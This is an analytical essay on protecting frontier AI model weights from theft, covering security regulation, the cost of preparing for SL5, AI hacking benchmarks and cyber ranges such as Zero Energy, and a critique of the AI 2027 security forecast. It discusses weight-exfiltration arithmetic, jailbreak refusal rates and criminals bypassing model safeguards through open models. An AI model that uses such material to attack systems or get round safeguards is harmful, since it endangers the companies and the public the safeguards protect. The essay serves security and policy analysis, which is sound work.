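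SB 53 sets no minimum level of protection, so a company that promised little and delivered it would comply, while one that promised SL4 and reached only SL3 could face a penalty. This gives companies a reason to promise less, and careful lawyers will probably advise them to. Anthropic already keeps its legal compliance documents separate from its voluntary policy, so its most ambitious aims do not automatically become legal duties.

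The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. It allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Signatories must name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders, and adopt measures that stop them. They must also consider other attackers they can expect, which might include states, but the code does not require them to reach any of RAND's levels.

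The code also exempts a model from the security commitment if a more capable model is available to download. With downloadable models about three months behind the leading ones, a company could soon stop applying these measures to a model that it no longer improves. This seems sensible, because few people would steal weights that are worse than free ones. The commitment still applies to the newest models, although EU law may not cover a model that a company uses only internally and outside Europe.

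The US federal government sets no general security level for private developers, but it once required them to report how they protected model weights from theft. Belfield described this requirement in September 2024 and proposed turning such reports into stricter standards over time. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting rules on the first day of his new administration in January 2025, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* recounts.

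Later federal measures mostly offer cooperation. In its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the US government told agencies to help AI developers protect their work from hackers and insiders. In June 2026, Trump signed an order that calls for working "collaboratively with the private sector" to protect intellectual property from theft by adversaries, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). The order also created a voluntary review of frontier models before release.

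In September 2026 the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The controls concern what models can do and whether they break into other systems. Mascellino mentions no required level of security for the weights. The accord creates no new regulation. Trump called it morally binding, while Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". An outside auditor could still be useful if companies let it examine their weight security.

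Proposals for a federal law were still unfinished in late 2026. Amodei's November outline has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and control over the pace of development. None is specifically about preventing weight theft, though risk assessments and audits could cover it.

A law requiring a set level of security would fix part of the incentive problem, because every company under it would bear similar costs and none would fall behind by adopting protections first. Belfield suggests making access to large numbers of advanced chips conditional on compliance, so that enforcement would not depend on inspectors catching every violation. The main weakness is that rules for American companies do not slow their Chinese competitors, so Belfield also proposes an international agreement under which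 countries without certified regulation could not import the best chips.

### Whether governments would share the cost

Governments have a reason to pay because they bear much of the harm that a company can ignore. They also have abilities that companies can't easily buy. Ladish argues that companies need state-level attackers to test their defences, since commercial testers are less skilled and can't legally plant spies or compromise a supplier. A government can also screen staff more thoroughly than a company can, and provide armed guards.

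Ladish doesn't want governments to take over completely. Many of the best defensive engineers, who also understand AI systems better, work at technology companies, which can pay them more than governments can. Hackers have also broken into the NSA and the FBI. Ladish therefore favours a partnership between governments and companies, perhaps with fewer and better protected sites, but worries about a government having exclusive control of such a powerful technology.

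Even strong incentives may not be enough to keep weights secure. The United States spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property behind the F-35 fighter and badly wanted to keep it secret. Chinese hackers still stole many of the plans, partly by breaking into less secure companies that worked on the project and moving on from there. An AI company that pays for excellent security at its own sites could similarly lose its weights through a cloud provider or another partner, so someone has to pay for protection there too.

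### Paying now for the option of SL5

The SL5 Task Force wants companies to start the slow preparation for SL5 now, so that its target of 2028 or 2029 remains achievable, and to leave the final six-month switch until they decide they need it. This approach is meant to avoid a dispute over whether companies should accept the full cost of SL5 today. Thiergart and colleagues warn that companies can't influence a chip's design once the chip maker has finished it.

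This separates the cost of preparation, which the company pays in advance, from the daily burden of isolated networks and escorted visitors, which it accepts only if it activates SL5. Preparation is worthwhile if the chance of needing SL5, multiplied by the value of having it in time, exceeds the cost of preparing. If preparation cost $500 million and the company saw a 20% chance of needing SL5, having it in time would have to be worth more than $2.5 billion. These figures are invented too, but they show why a company that doubts it will need SL5 might still prepare for it.

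The approach suits companies close to automating their own research, which the draft standard is meant for, because they would give up the least by disconnecting their best model. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, close to the Task Force's target date.

AI companies have shown some interest. The Task Force's acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, though Thiergart and colleagues note that being listed does not imply endorsement. A contract for special chips or a data centre redesign would be much better evidence that a company was buying the option, because either costs far more than sending experts to workshops.

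The harder problem is whether a company that had prepared for SL5 would activate it. The decision would probably come when its models were becoming extremely valuable and competition was most intense, so slower research would hurt most. If the company waited for its rivals to activate SL5 first, it would have spent the money without getting the protection. A law or an agreement between companies could specify in advance which model capability requires all of them to activate SL5.

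Six months is also a long time for the weights to be exposed. An attacker could run three consecutive operations of two months each, the period used in Dean's Weights Security Levels, and a state with long-standing access might need only one. Moving the weights to an isolated network afterwards would not recover a stolen copy. To protect a particular model, the company would have to activate SL5 at least six months before the training run produced weights worth stealing, which is before anyone had measured what the model could do.

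## What do hacking benchmarks show about human attackers who use AI?

How much protection a company needs depends on what attackers can do, and AI is changing that quickly. Researchers track this change mainly with hacking benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for AI systems. But the attackers who might steal model weights are people, and some have advantages that these benchmarks don't measure, such as an insider at the company, a team that can enter a building, or a government's legal powers.

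A benchmark score is evidence about how much AI might add to some steps of an operation. For any given attacker, the quantity that matters is

added chance of success = chance with AI − chance without AI

Most benchmarks test the AI working alone, so they don't directly measure how often human attackers who use AI would succeed. They do give a rough minimum for unskilled attackers, because someone who can start the same model on the same target, with its safeguards switched off, should succeed about as often as the model does alone. This minimum is of little use for a leading state, whose hackers could probably have done most of the tasks without AI.

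### Puzzles with a checkable answer

In a capture-the-flag task, the contestant looks for a weakness in a small program or website and uses it to obtain a secret string of text, the flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) is an AI benchmark made of 40 of these tasks from four professional-level competitions. The tasks test skills such as cryptography, web security and reverse engineering (working out what a finished program does). Dean's security forecast for *AI 2027* extrapolates from Cybench scores.

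The AI enters a command on a computer equipped with hacking tools, reads the result and chooses the next command. It repeats this until it submits an answer or reaches a limit, which was 15 rounds in the main 2024 test. It gets 1 for finding the flag and 0 otherwise, and its overall score is the share of tasks it solves. Many tasks were too hard for the models of 2024, so Zhang and colleagues also divided each task into smaller questions that earn partial credit.

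Cybench rates a task's difficulty by its first-solve time, the time the fastest human team took in the original competition. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. The best model in the main test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 7 of the 40 tasks (17.5%). Without smaller questions to guide them, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes.

The 11-minute figure is the time of the fastest of many teams, so a typical professional would probably need longer. But a team may have left a task until late in the competition, which would make that task look harder than it is.

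Those results are out of date. In *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026), Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues report that a specialised model called alias2 solved 25 of 33 Cybench tasks, or 76%, and they see signs of saturation. Most of them work for Alias Robotics, the company that makes alias2. They allowed three attempts at each task and up to 300 rounds per attempt, and these looser limits account for part of the rise from 17.5%. The rest is still a large improvement in about 18 months. The best models have now nearly solved Cybench, so it can do little to distinguish them from one another.

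Scores also depend on the software around the model. When Zhang and colleagues gave two models a more flexible command window and three attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 17.5% to 20%, while GPT-4o's fell from 17.5% to 10%. The effect was larger in a test by the US contractor Booz Allen. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only Claude Mythos finished breaking into a live network, until a cheap piece of supporting software closed the gap for other models. A criminal who can't get the best model may therefore be able to compensate with better software, so a low score for a freely available model is weak reassurance.

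### How long a task can AI complete?

A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR developed the method for software engineering, and Peters (2025) applied it to hacking by combining five benchmarks. Researchers record which tasks the AI solves, estimate how long each one takes a human, and fit a curve that falls as tasks get longer. A simple curve of this kind is

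chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls. If *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is always shorter, and if *b* is 1, it is a quarter of *h*. A model with a three-hour horizon at 50% would then have only a 45-minute horizon at 80%, so horizons at different success rates can't be compared directly.

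The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an 80% success threshold. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a collection of self-contained hacking tasks. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks, and experts estimated the times for the rest. It gives the AI 2.5 million tokens per task, which makes models comparable but understates what they can do with more. Under these conditions, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

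Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, published a similar study in 2026. Peters, whose earlier work led to the founding of Lyptus, says the study drew on ten professional security practitioners. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex reached a 50% horizon of about three hours when given two million tokens.

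If a horizon doubles every *D* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12 ÷ *D*) in a year. The table gives this factor for the published estimates.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | About 5 months | 5.3-fold |
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, February 2026, for progress since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| Lyptus, 2026, for progress since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
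| Lyptus, 2026, for progress since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |

The recent estimates of doubling time agree fairly well, and AISI's stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model it leaves out. The horizon estimates vary much more. In June 2025 Peters put the best models at six minutes, and the three-hour figure is 30 times as long. At a five-month doubling time, that growth would take about two years, but both newer models existed by April 2026. Progress may have sped up, but a change of method probably explains much of the difference, since the 2025 study gave each model only one attempt per task.

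AISI can no longer measure the horizons of the strongest models well. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the tasks that take an expert more than eight hours, in every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them and solved the sixth reliably when AISI lifted the token limit. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so the tests can't show where these models would start to fail. AISI says both models clearly beat its earlier trends, but it doesn't know whether they mark a new, faster trend.

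Twelve hours is still a small fraction of the work in a serious theft. Ten professionals working for three months, roughly an OC3 operation, put in about 4,800 hours, 400 times as much. But this comparison understates how useful AI is to a human attacker, who can divide a long operation into short tasks, give the AI the ones it does well and handle the rest.

### Simulated company networks

A cyber range is a simulated network used to test whether an AI can link many steps into one attack. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a small company. It finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. A newer version of the model finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10.

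Success on a long range can rise suddenly. If each of 32 steps has the same, independent chance of success and the AI can't retry, a 90% chance per step gives a 3% chance of finishing, while 99% gives 72%. Under these simplified assumptions, success rises from 3 to 6 attempts in 10 when the chance per step rises from about 96.3% to 98.4%. One model may therefore always fail and the next usually succeed, giving developers and governments little warning.

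This happened on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no deliberate weak path for the AI to find, and AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a test of whether models can discover a path for themselves. The table combines the results in Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) and Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

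| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The target, a fictional company, resembles an AI developer in some ways. It does sensitive commercial research and keeps its office, administration and research systems separate. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The models received only the goal of taking administrative control of the research systems. They ran experiments and built their own tools to reach it, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

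The most important limitation is that no security staff or AI were watching the network for intrusions and responding to them, though its machines had automatic protection. A real company would have had a median of 15 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra. Whether it would have noticed is unknown, because the models had no reason to hide from human defenders in these runs.

Zorz lists other conditions that helped the models. AISI switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' built-in protections, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A setup error also gave the models more starting access than AISI intended. It is uncertain how much this affected the success rate, so the result does not show that the models could have broken in from outside.

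In some ways, the attack was harder than one on a real company would be. Zero Energy is small, tidy and entirely on its own premises, while real companies have forgotten machines, old software and employees whom an attacker can deceive. AISI also notes that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human directing the AI might improve the results.

Results on real software are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra solved none in the hardest group, "Elite". Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the model found exploitable zero-days in browsers and operating systems on its own, but that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

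OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cyber capability, and AISI considers its own results consistent with that. A model qualifies if it can either develop working zero-day attacks against many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Neither criterion corresponds to one of RAND's security levels. "Hardened" may describe a well-configured office network or a sealed device under armed guard, so a "Critical" rating does not imply that a model could defeat SL4.

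### Which ways of stealing weights the tests cover

RAND's list of 38 attack methods is useful for checking how much of a theft these tests cover. The table compares the list's nine categories with Cybench and Zero Energy.

| RAND category and number of methods | Coverage by Cybench and Zero Energy |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Good: both test the discovery and use of software flaws |
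| Compromising existing credentials (4) | Partial: the targets have login systems but no staff to deceive |
| Undermining the access control system (4) | Partial: Zero Energy has realistic controls but no deliberate backdoors |
| Bypassing the main security system (3) | Slight: Zero Energy lacks the forgotten systems of a real company |
| AI-specific methods (5) | None: the goal is never to attack an AI model or steal its weights |
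| Nontrivial access to data or networks (3) | None: the AI starts with a network connection |
| Unauthorised physical access (7) | None |
| Supply chain attacks (3) | None: the target has no outside suppliers to attack |
| Human intelligence (5) | None: nobody can be bribed, coerced or planted |

The benchmarks cover only four of the categories, which contain 15 of the 38 methods, and they test only some of those 15. The other 23 include most of the methods that RAND considers likely to work only for states. The skills that current benchmarks test would not help a criminal gang get an armed team into a data centre. AI could help with parts of the untested methods, for example by writing persuasive messages to an employee, but hacking benchmarks don't measure that.

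The tests also stop early. Control of the research systems was the end of Zero Energy, but a thief who reached that point would still have to find the weights, obtain them unencrypted and send terabytes out unnoticed. As a rough approximation,

chance of theft = chance of getting in × chance of getting the file out

Brown and colleagues' formula gives an attacker who has got in a 28% chance of getting the file out, assuming a 2 TB file compressed 16-fold, 1 GB of covert traffic a day and a 1% daily chance of detection. If AI raises the attacker's chance of getting in from 20% to 80%, the chance of theft rises from about 6% to 22%. But if the defender limits covert traffic to 0.1 GB a day, the transfer takes 1,250 days and almost certainly fails, however good the AI is at getting in.

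Both figures would change if AI affected the second half of the theft. AI might help an attacker disguise the traffic or avoid detection, but Zero Energy did not test either. A sensible extension would be to put a large file in the research systems, limit bandwidth and employ defenders for several weeks. That test would be much closer to weight theft, but slower and more expensive than a $168 run.

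### How much AI helps a person

To measure directly how much AI helps human attackers, researchers would need a different kind of experiment, in which they recruit people of similar skill, give a random half access to AI, and compare how many in each group complete the same attack. They would need to repeat it for amateurs and experts, because AI could help one group much more than the other. For example, if AI raised amateurs' success rate from 5% to 60% and experts' from 70% to 85%, it would add 55 percentage points for amateurs but only 15 for experts. According to Zorz, AISI did not measure how much AI helps human attackers in the Zero Energy tests.

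Some older work comes closer to testing a human attacker who uses AI. PentestGPT, a system from 2023, planned attacks while a human carried out the commands and corrected its mistakes. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that it placed 24th among 248 teams in a capture-the-flag competition. There was no matching human team without AI, so the ranking doesn't show how much PentestGPT contributed.

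A later system, CAI, took about 31 hours in total on 54 tasks and cost $109, while human contestants took 355 hours, at an estimated labour cost of $17,218. Nearly all the savings came from tasks rated very easy or medium, and CAI was slower than the humans on the hardest ones. This suggests that AI first saved skilled attackers time on routine work and helped less with the difficult parts. These results are from 2025, though, and the pattern may well have changed with the models that solved Zero Energy.

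Money is no longer much of an obstacle for amateurs. RAND's weakest class of attacker, OC1, has $1,000 and several days, enough for nearly six median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. When RAND defined OC1 in 2024, attacking a comparable network would have required a skilled professional. If an amateur could get the same model without safeguards, RAND's low scores for OC1's digital attacks would be badly out of date.

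OpenAI's safeguards make it harder for attackers to get this help. OpenAI reports that the public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Ten independent attempts against Astra would still have a 59% chance of at least one success, but real attempts aren't independent, and an attack takes many successful requests in a row. OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky. The safeguards are probably a serious obstacle for an amateur and a smaller one for a patient group with many accounts.

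Attackers can also avoid AI models' safeguards. In November 2026, the NCSC reported that criminals were combining hacking software built for security testing with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Downloadable models are months behind the best closed ones, so the safeguards on a closed model delay the spread of its abilities more than they prevent it.

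### What real attackers have done with AI

Evidence from actual attacks has a great advantage over benchmarks because it involves real defenders and human attackers with their own aims. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 software makers were releasing fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC said it had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

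The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses these attackers used was new, and that the tools gave them no capability beyond what a typical attacker already had. AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Similarly, in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile groups without fundamentally changing their goals.

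An increase in the number of attacks is enough to raise the risk to weights, because the risks from separate attempts add up. But fixing a well-known weakness stops every automated attempt that relies on it, so the rise the NCSC observed is more dangerous to companies with poor basic security than to one at SL3.

Investigators may also find it harder to judge whom they are facing. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) classified a year of cases in which attackers used AI by the techniques involved. They found patterns that challenge the usual assumption that groups are more dangerous if they are technically sophisticated or use more techniques. A company can therefore no longer be confident that a state is behind an advanced attack, and it can't infer from seeing only simple attacks that its enemies are weak.

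These reports cover only attacks that somebody noticed. They are decent evidence that AI has so far mainly increased the volume of ordinary attacks, but poor evidence of how much it has helped intelligence services.

### Could a small group match a state?

Zero-days were so slow to find that having a stock of them used to be one of the clearest differences between states and everyone else. If a model can find usable flaws for a few hundred dollars, a gang of ten could have an ability that RAND's experts associated mainly with leading intelligence services.

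The gang would still lack most of what makes an OC5 operation dangerous. A state can intercept communications, force a supplier to cooperate and place an agent in a job years in advance. States will also use AI, and may have models that outsiders can't get. AI probably narrows the gap in hacking skill between the gang and a state but leaves a large gap in overall capability.

Even the smaller change matters to a company that wants to stop OC3 operations, because RAND designed SL3 around what criminal groups and insiders could do in 2024. A gang may now attack with some of the digital skills of OC4, and an insider with no hacking experience may be able to bypass technical controls that once took an expert to defeat. Measures that work whatever the attacker's skill, such as hardware limits on outgoing data and a second person's approval, lose less value than software that is secure only if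 it has no undiscovered flaws.

### Whether AI helps defenders as much

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine published arguments that cyber conflict favours the attacker and nine that it favours the defender, and examines how AI might affect them. Because AI could shift the balance in either direction, a model's hacking score alone can't show which side gains.

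Defenders have some advantages. A software maker has its own source code, can examine it for months before release, and removes a flaw for everyone who installs the fix. AISI notes that defenders have reported significant advances in using recent models to find vulnerabilities. Much of this work seems to be reaching users, given the record number of fixes in 2026.

But after a flaw is found, somebody still has to check the report, write a fix that breaks nothing else, and persuade thousands of customers to install it. Suppose, for illustration, that a company installs a fix 14 days after its release, and attackers need 30 days from the release to work out how to exploit the flaw. The company is safe from that attack. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the company is exposed for 13 days, even though it installs fixes as quickly as before. The known weaknesses in the NCSC's November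 cases show that attackers do find many targets that have not fixed old problems.

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that defenders also can't use AI as freely as attackers can. He expects AI-enabled attacks to grow as automated defences struggle to keep up. The difference is probably largest for actions that could disrupt a business. An attacker loses little if an AI crashes someone else's server, but a defender whose AI wrongly shuts down a payment system may cause more damage than the intruder would have.

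Experiments have not settled whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite an analysis in which Potter and colleagues expect AI to help attackers more, and a study in which Balassone and colleagues found no statistically detectable advantage for attackers when defenders also used AI. Balassone also co-authored the paper by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, so the citation is not an independent endorsement. Failing to detect an advantage also does not show that the two sides are equal, especially in simulations that leave out slow repairs and tired staff.

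After the Zero Energy results, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in AI changes the risk calculation for every organisation. Leading AI companies are better placed than most to respond. They get the strongest models first, and can use them to search their own systems for vulnerabilities for months before criminals have anything similar. They also control the machines that hold the weights and can install a fix the same day. Their cloud providers, contractors and software suppliers may be slower.

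## How does a forecast combine investment and attacker capability?

To say whether weights will be safe in a given year, a forecaster has to guess what defences companies will have built by then and what attackers will be able to do. Dean makes both guesses in the security forecast for *AI 2027* and publishes the numbers, so readers can check how much each guess affects the forecast.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Dean and four co-authors, is a detailed story in which AI reaches superhuman ability by the end of 2027. The leading US company is the fictional OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival is DeepCent. The story has two endings, and Dean's figures follow the one in which the US and China keep racing. The five authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AI to reach general human ability, but their median estimates were somewhat later. Dean's forecast therefore describes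 how security might develop if AI advanced that fast, rather than predicting what will happen in 2027.

### What the levels require

Under Dean's Weights Security Levels (WSL), a company at WSL3 has a 95% chance of stopping an OC3 operation that tries to steal its best model's weights in under two months.

The two months could cover the whole operation or only the time needed to move the file out. Dean probably means the transfer, because the forecast keeps RAND's descriptions of state operations that last a year or more and calculates how fast the file would have to leave. If so, a theft with a three-month transfer doesn't count against the level. This cut-off is sensible in the story, where AI advances so quickly in 2027 that a three-month-old model has lost much of its value. If AI advanced more slowly, a theft with a three-month transfer would do nearly as much harm as one with a two-month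 transfer, and the definition would be too lenient.

| Date | Size of the weights | Transfer rate a thief needs, according to Dean | OpenBrain | DeepCent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1 TB | 0.5 TB a month | WSL 2.2 | WSL 0.5 |
| December 2025 | 4 TB | 1 TB a month | WSL 2.7 | WSL 1.2 |
| December 2026 | 8 TB | 2.5 TB a month | WSL 3.3 | WSL 3.4 |
| April 2027 | 10 TB | 5 TB a month | WSL 3.8 | WSL 4.2 |
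| August 2027 | 8 TB | 4 TB a month | WSL 4.3 | WSL 4.6 |
| December 2027 | 5 TB | 2.5 TB a month | WSL 5 | WSL 5 |

In the forecast, China steals OpenBrain's best model, Agent-2, in February 2027, when OpenBrain's WSL is between 3.3 and 3.8. Dean doesn't explain the decimals. A second version of the table rounds them down, so a company at 3.8 counts as WSL3. Such a company has presumably done most of the work needed to stop an OC4 operation, but you can't tell from the score whether its chance of stopping one is, say, 50% or 90%.

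### Why OpenBrain improves its security

Dean explains the path mostly through incentives. The forecast assumes that at the end of 2024, about 1,000 employees at a leading US company could work with the weights in their daily research. Protection against insiders was therefore too weak for WSL3, though Dean thought an established company such as Google might have reached it. Dean expected little improvement in 2025 because good open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek made the leading companies' weights less special, and because broad access to the weights helped researchers work.

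In the forecast, OpenBrain's six-month lead over China becomes worth protecting in 2026, when OpenBrain's models start to speed up AI research. The lead can then grow, because better models help to build the next ones. OpenBrain reaches WSL3, mainly by restricting the high-bandwidth internet connections that leave its data centres. DeepCent starts with much weaker security but improves faster, because the Chinese government merges the country's AI companies into one project and fears American sabotage.

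In *AI 2027*, the US government steps in after the theft. Until then, the President had only added security requirements to OpenBrain's defence contract, and these came too late to matter. The White House now puts military and intelligence staff on the company's security team. Everyone who works on the models needs a security clearance, and in August the government wiretaps employees and catches the last Chinese spy. Dean estimates that a top-priority government effort would take about 12 months to get from WSL3 to WSL5.

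The forecast puts the theft in February and WSL5 in December, ten months later, so a 12-month effort to reach WSL5 has to begin about two months before the theft that is supposed to help cause it. Dean calls the effort only "partially" a response to the theft, so it could have started earlier.

Relying on a theft to trigger security spending also creates a weakness that changing a few dates would not fix, because a theft that nobody notices can't trigger any spending. In the story, an AI that monitors network traffic detects the transfer and alerts the company's leaders, who tell the White House. If it had missed the transfer, OpenBrain might have stayed near WSL3 for much of 2027, leaving China free to try to steal the next model.

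### What the polls said, and what Dean did with them

Dean supports several of these assumptions with anonymous polls of people at AI security workshops. In November 2024, 27 people at a workshop in Berkeley responded to three statements:

- A state will most likely steal a US company's frontier weights before 2030. Twenty-one agreed (78%), four were neutral and two disagreed.
- No AI company will voluntarily reach SL5 for its weights unless the law requires or strongly encourages it and the US government helps. Seventeen agreed (63%), five were neutral and five disagreed.
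- If the government made AI security its top defence priority, with more than $100 billion, it would take less than six months to bring a whole frontier AI project to SL5. Fifteen disagreed (56%), six were neutral and six agreed.

The 78% is the share of respondents who agreed with the statement, not the probability of a theft. Someone could agree whether they thought the chance of a theft was 55% or 99%. People who attend an AI security workshop are also probably more worried about theft than most security professionals. Still, only two of the 27 disagreed, which is good evidence that this group expected states to succeed.

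The answers about six months are consistent with Dean's 12-month climb but are only weak evidence for it, because a respondent who expected SL5 to take five years would also have disagreed.

A smaller poll in January 2025 collected probability estimates. Dean describes ten participants, though the stated response rate of 90% may mean only nine answered. The table compares three of the estimates with what happens in the forecast.

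| Event | Poll | Dean's forecast | Dean's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US government learns within a month that a state has stolen frontier weights in 2027 | 46.9% | It learns within four weeks | The government watches AI more closely in the scenario |
| After learning of a Chinese theft, the government urgently raises security to SL5 within six months | 32.8% | The climb takes about 12 months | The poll made six months look unlikely |
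| Stargate, a giant US data-centre project, or a cluster of similar size meets SL5 before 2028 | 41.5% | The leading US project reaches WSL5 around the end of 2027 | AI advances faster and the government is more involved in the scenario |

Dean discloses each of these changes, and the reasons for them are fair in a conditional forecast. If AI is about to transform the world, officials will probably pay more attention than the respondents assumed. But Dean doesn't say how far the probabilities rose, so readers can't tell whether WSL 5 by the end of 2027 has a 50% or a 90% chance within the scenario. The poll's 41.5% better summarizes what the respondents believed about the real world than the forecast's "WSL 5" does.

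The 12-month estimate has less support than the other two. The poll covered only a six-month period, and its 32.8% result is compatible with a climb that takes one year or three years, or with no climb. The poll also measured something slightly different from what Dean uses it to estimate, because a government could intervene urgently within six months and finish the work much later.

### From hacking puzzles to teams of experts

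To forecast capability, Dean first estimates how the best AI inside each company would score on Cybench, the set of 40 hacking puzzles. The AI gets ten attempts at each puzzle, learns each time whether its answer was right, and may cost no more than a human doing the same work. The estimates for OpenBrain are 40% in December 2024, 80% in December 2025 and 100% in December 2026.

Dean extends the scores with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that rises quickly in the middle and flattens as it nears its limit. The curve through 40% and 80% reaches about 96% after another year and never reaches 100%. That small shortfall matters because the next step depends on the AI solving even the longest puzzles, which may well be the last it learns to solve.

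The fastest human team took about 25 hours on the longest puzzle. Dean converts this into a "hacking horizon", the length of task at which an AI succeeds half the time, measured by how long a top five-person team would need. The conversion makes two assumptions:

- Real hacking tasks are less clearly specified than puzzles. An AI that solves nearly all puzzles of a given difficulty would therefore solve only about half of the comparable real tasks.
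- Puzzles always have a solution, whereas a team facing a real target might have to try about five approaches before one worked. Dean therefore divides the 25 hours by five, which gives a hacking horizon of five hours.

Dean offers no data for the factor of five. The reasoning is also hard to follow, because a team that has to try five approaches needs more time, which by itself would lengthen the horizon. Dean evidently divides by five because real tasks are harder than puzzles of the same length. Such an adjustment is reasonable, but a factor of two or twenty would be about as easy to defend.

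Once an AI has solved every puzzle, Cybench can't measure further progress. Dean assumes that after that, hacking ability grows with the AI research multiplier, which is how many times faster a company's research goes with AI's help. With a multiplier of 5, OpenBrain makes five weeks' worth of algorithmic progress in one week. The table shows the figures for OpenBrain.

| Date | Research multiplier | Hacking horizon | Experts the AI could replace on an eight-hour job |
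|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 2 | 5 hours | 3 |
| April 2027 | 5 | 24 hours | 15 |
| August 2027 | 25 | 400 hours | 250 |
| December 2027 | 1,000 | 200,000 hours | 100,000 |

For the last column, Dean turns the horizon into hours of work and divides by the length of the job:

number of experts = hacking horizon × 5 people ÷ length of the job

For August 2027, this is 400 × 5 ÷ 8 = 250, so OpenBrain's AI could supposedly do as much in one working day as 250 top hackers. The calculation assumes that 250 people get 50 times as much done per hour as five people. Dean acknowledges that large teams may be less efficient, or may gain from specialising, and assumes that these effects roughly cancel out.

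A mismatch between success rates matters more. The hacking horizon describes tasks on which the AI succeeds 50% of the time, but Dean defines the number of experts by tasks on which the AI succeeds 95% of the time. Under the simple curve used earlier for time horizons, with *b* = 1, the 95% horizon is one nineteenth of the 50% horizon. A 400-hour horizon then shrinks to 21 hours, and 250 experts to 13. The true number depends on how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, which nobody can know for an AI that doesn't exist.

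Some of DeepCent's figures also don't follow from Dean's method. Its ten-hour horizon in April 2027 should give about 6 experts, but the table lists 15. Its 4,000-hour horizon in December should give 2,500, but the table lists 5,000.

### How much depends on the research multiplier

Dean doesn't state the rule that connects the multiplier to the hacking horizon. In OpenBrain's numbers, the horizon grows with roughly the 1.7th power of the multiplier, so doubling the multiplier makes the horizon about 3.2 times as long. DeepCent's multiplier grows 2.5-fold between April and August 2027, which would lengthen its horizon about fivefold under the same pattern, but the table shows a tenfold increase. Dean may have had reasons to treat the companies differently, or may have estimated each figure by eye.

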